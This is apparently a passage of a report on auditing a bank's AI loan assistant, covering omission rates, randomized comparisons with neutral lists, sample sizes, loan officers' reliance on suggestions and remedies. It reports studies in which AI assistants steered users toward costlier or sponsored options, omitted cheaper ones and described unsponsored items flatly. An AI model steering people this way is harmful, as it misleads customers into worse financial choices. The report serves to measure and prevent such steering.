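This may be because Lo's models could only choose from a fixed list, whereas open-ended advice leaves more room for assumptions about the customer. But Wu and colleagues' models also had fixed options and still recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed rich. The bank can't assume a fixed list protects its customers, so it should test both fixed-list and open-ended questions.

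Unusable replies can distort these comparisons. One of Lo's models failed to give a readable answer in 4.7% of conversations with no identity cue, but in only 2.4% with one set of names. Lo therefore recalculated the results with the missing answers set to the most extreme values and still found no clear difference.

Pairs with identical wording also miss differences in how people write. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) simulated the finances of people who followed a language model's advice, using prompts that survey respondents had written. The simulated people built up more wealth when the prompts came from men, people with higher financial literacy or people who had used AI before. The bank could therefore base some test messages on real customers' questions, with personal details removed.

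### Counting what the assistant leaves out

An auditor needs a complete list of what the assistant could have mentioned to count what it left out. For each renter, Lo gave the models a list of 120 real listings, 40 of which met the renter's limits on rent, bedrooms and commuting time. The models recommended five. They nearly always respected the limits, but for 39% of the flats they recommended, the list included another that was cheaper, closer to work and had at least as many bedrooms. The better flat typically cost $900 a month less. Some renters might still prefer the recommended flat for its light or condition, which the data did not cover. Most of the listings were also expensive, so the savings might be smaller in an ordinary flat search.

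The bank can build its list from its own eligibility rules:

omission rate = eligible loans not mentioned ÷ all eligible loans

If 200 test customers qualify for four loans each, 800 in total, and the assistant mentions 480, the omission rate is 40%. That rate counts every loan equally, although leaving out a loan that another matches or beats on every term does no harm. The auditors should also count how often the assistant leaves out the cheapest eligible loan, and how much more the loan it favours would cost. If the cheapest is missing from 70 of the 200 conversations, 35% of these customers could be in the same position as the borrower with the boiler.

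The auditors can also record whether each reply that quotes a loan gives the total interest, the fees, any charge for early repayment, any deadline on the offer and a way to reach an employee.

The bank should be careful when comparing omission rates over time. In Lo's tests, the share of recommended flats that were worse than another on the list ranged from 18% to 51%, mostly depending on how many suitable flats the model saw, but the extra rent compared with the best choices stayed between $518 and $564 a month. If the bank launched five new loans, its omission rate could likewise rise with no change in the assistant, so the extra cost to customers is probably a better figure to track.

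### Comparing customers' choices with a neutral list

These tests show what the assistant writes, but not whether customers act on it. To find out, the bank gives some customers, chosen at random, a plain list of every loan they qualify for, with the total cost of each. The others use the assistant. The bank then compares how many in each group take the cheapest loan.

The FCA's other pilot was a test of this kind. Ahmed and colleagues asked 9,305 British adults to imagine that they could save £200 a month, would not need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate. They then chose between four types of savings account, and the right answer was a regular saver account. One group read an ordinary page of questions and answers, another had the page and a chatbot, and another had only the chatbot.

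Of the people given the page, 49% chose the right account. Adding the chatbot to the page made no significant difference. Of those given only the chatbot, about 37% chose correctly. About a quarter of that group never opened it and so saw no guidance, but this does not explain the whole gap, because even those who opened it and asked at least one follow-up question were right only 40% of the time.

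The researchers would have missed most of this if they had relied on a quiz or a satisfaction survey. The chatbot-only group answered 83% of questions about the accounts correctly, compared with 85% for the group with the page. People who had seen the chatbot were also more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in the future.

The result is weak evidence of how well today's assistants would do. The chatbot was a script with text from an older model and three preset follow-up questions, and users couldn't type their own. Its text also differed from the page's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the chat format. The experiment is still a good model for the bank's test, partly because Ahmed and colleagues counted everyone assigned to the chatbot, including those who ignored it. If the bank counted only the customers who opened the chat,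 it would be comparing unusually interested people with everyone else.

Comparing the assistant with a neutral list measures only part of its decision influence. Suppose 80% of customers choose loan A when the assistant favours it, 60% with a neutral list and 30% when the assistant favours loan B. The assistant's influence is 50 percentage points, but the bank would measure a gap of only 20 or 30 points, depending on which loan its assistant favours. Measuring the full 50 would require a version that favours the worse loan. The bank should test that version only on volunteers using play money, as the Bayreuth researchers did.

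### How many people a test needs

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares choosing the cheapest loan in the two groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 reflects two common standards, 80% power and 5% significance. The test has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of the given size if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the assistant makes no difference. For a shift from 50% to 60%, *n* is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 385.

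| Shift to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | About 90 |
| 50% to 60% | About 385 |
| 50% to 55% | About 1,560 |
| 50% to 52% | About 9,800 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many people. The FCA planned for 3,300 people per group so that it could detect a difference of 3.8 points, with a stricter significance level because it was making two comparisons.

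The bank may need more people than the table lists, because many customers will ignore the assistant. If 40% of those assigned to it open it, and it shifts their choices by 10 percentage points, the shift across the whole group is only 4 points. Detecting a shift that small takes about 2,450 people per group. A small lender might have to run the test for a year or settle for detecting only large effects. With the second option, a result of "no significant difference" would not show that the assistant is harmless.

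### Override rates, review times and appeals

Between audits, the bank needs warning signs that take less work to check. Suppose it also gives its loan officers a version of the assistant that summarises each application and suggests approving or refusing it. The officers override 3% of the suggestions.

The bank should expect an override rate of 3% if the assistant is right 97% of the time and the officers are careful. But the rate could also be 3% if the assistant were right only 85% of the time and the officers accepted almost everything, and about 12 wrong decisions in every 100 would then go through. To tell these cases apart, the bank could give officers 50 practice files with suggestions that specialists have confirmed are wrong. If the officers reject 45 of them, the low override rate probably reflects good advice, but if they reject only five, they are not examining the advice.

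Review times are most useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be thorough. An officer who closes a 20-page file after 40 seconds has not read it. Keeping it open for half an hour is weaker evidence of a thorough review, because the officer may have been doing something else. Longer reviews are also not always more accurate. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, the slowest group was no more accurate overall than the fastest.

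Their experiment also gives a reason to follow the same officers over time. Between the practice round and the main round, people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, came to need less evidence before saying yes. This did not happen to people who worked alone or explored the evidence without a recommendation. If loan officers change in the same way, a check in their first week with the assistant would miss it, so the bank should count both kinds of error each quarter.

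Appeals and complaints can reveal specific faults, such as the assistant repeatedly misreading a document. To learn how common the faults are, the bank would need a random sample that includes decisions and chats nobody has questioned, as with the refusals in the UnitedHealth case.

### Showing every eligible loan

The most direct remedy for omission is to show each customer all the loans she qualifies for, but telling a language model to do so may not work. In one of Lo's tests, every flat on the list was suitable and the model was clearly told to minimise the rent. Its five recommendations included the cheapest flat 94% of the time when the list had 10 flats, but only 54% when it had 80. The more expensive models were no better at finding low rents when the renter put rent first.

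Lo's solution is to have ordinary software filter and sort the options, while the model interprets the customer's request and explains the results. The software needs to do both the filtering and the sorting. When it removed the unsuitable flats but the model still ranked the rest, the share of recommendations that were worse than another flat fell only from 39% to 35%. Lo suggests that the same kind of audit would work for loans, using the rate, term and fees.

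A bank with 12 loans would spend little on the software, but it would sell fewer of its expensive loans. Customers would have more to read, and some may give up on a long list, so the bank could show the three cheapest loans first and put the rest one click away. The list could also rank loans by the wrong measure, since a borrower who expects to repay within a year may do better with a higher rate and no early repayment charge. The assistant could still steer her by describing the cheapest loan flatly, as the bookselling chatbot did with unsponsored books, and the others warmly.

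### Keeping sales targets out of the instructions

The evidence for this limit is fairly strong. In the e-book experiment, instructions to promote the sponsored books more than doubled the share of shoppers who chose one. The main cost of the limit is lost revenue. If 300 borrowers a year took the 9% loan instead of the 14% one, the bank would lose about $150,000 in interest over the life of those loans.

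Removing the target is safer than telling the agent to put the customer first. That instruction backfired with GPT-5.1 in the flight tests. When Claude 4.5 Opus did not reason at length first, it recommended the sponsored flight much less often whether the instruction told it to serve the customer or the company. The bank therefore has to rerun its paired conversations whenever it changes the instructions or the model.

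Choosing between versions of the assistant by how many applications they produce can also act as a sales target, even if nobody has written one into the instructions, because the bank will favour a version that steers customers. A gap in the documents can cause steering too, without any commercial motive.

### Having staff judge first

The experiments on human review generally support having a loan officer record her own view before she sees the suggestion. Better tools alongside the suggestion are not a good substitute. Benk and Miller's participants who saw a recommendation and could also explore other interpretations of the evidence still needed less evidence to say yes than people working alone.

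If the bank receives 10,000 applications a year and a proper first judgement takes 15 minutes, officers will spend 2,500 hours a year on this. Requiring first judgements for only a random 5% of applications would take 125 hours and still show how often the suggestion changes an officer's mind, but it would protect few applicants. Officers could also avoid making a real first judgement by entering "refuse" for everything and waiting for the suggestion. The bank could detect this by checking whether their first judgements vary with the applicants' circumstances.

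### Offering a person and keeping a record

An easy way to reach an employee helps when customers know that something is wrong, as do those caught in bank chatbots' "doom loops". If 5% of 100,000 chats a year lead to a ten-minute call, those calls take about 830 hours of staff time a year.

This would not have helped the borrower with the boiler, who had no reason to call. The bank could offer a call before the application link appears, so an employee can check for a cheaper loan. But employees can also steer borrowers, as the Bayreuth experiment and the allegations against Navient suggest. The bank should include these calls in its audit and not pay staff more for finishing them quickly.

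Records make it possible to investigate afterwards. The US Education Department could count the Navient calls that mentioned only forbearance because it had recordings. For each chat, the bank should keep the full text, the order in which the loans appeared, the version of the model and its instructions, and the list of loans the customer qualified for at the time. Without that list, an investigator reading the boiler chat two years later would see a true statement about a 14% loan but couldn't tell that the customer had also qualified for one at 9%.

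Storing the chats costs little, but they contain details of people's debts and health, so the bank has to restrict access and delete them after a set period. The records are also useful only if someone reads them. Two employees who each read 50 random chats a month would probably notice a common omission fairly soon.

### Reclassifying the assistant

The last limit is a rule that changes the assistant's official role if its influence passes a set threshold. A bank that calls its assistant "information only" is treating the customer as an "operator" with a tool, on the scale of autonomy that Mills set out for the FCA. If most customers take whichever loan the assistant favours, the assistant is closer to the "consultant" level. The bank would then apply the standards it uses for advice, such as checking that a loan suits the customer and documenting why.

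Suppose the bank sets the level at 20 percentage points of decision influence, measured with volunteers. With 385 people in each group, the margin of error is about 7 points, so if the result is 18, the true influence could be anywhere from 11 to 25. The bank has to decide in advance how to treat such a result. It could reclassify the assistant unless the whole range is below 20. This is cautious, but it would sometimes add checks to an assistant that doesn't need them.

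Nobody seems to have tested such a rule in practice. An assistant that reliably led people to the cheapest loan could exceed the limit on influence, and its operator might make it vaguer to avoid that. Reclassification should therefore bring more checks rather than a ban, and the bank should separately track how many customers end up with a dominated loan. Someone outside the team that runs the assistant should choose the volunteers, because the bank could otherwise cheat by picking people who already know a lot about loans.

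None of the four laws on automated decisions sets a numerical level, so for now each lender would have to choose its own. British lenders may get some help from the FCA, which was expected to publish examples of good and poor practice before the end of 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.
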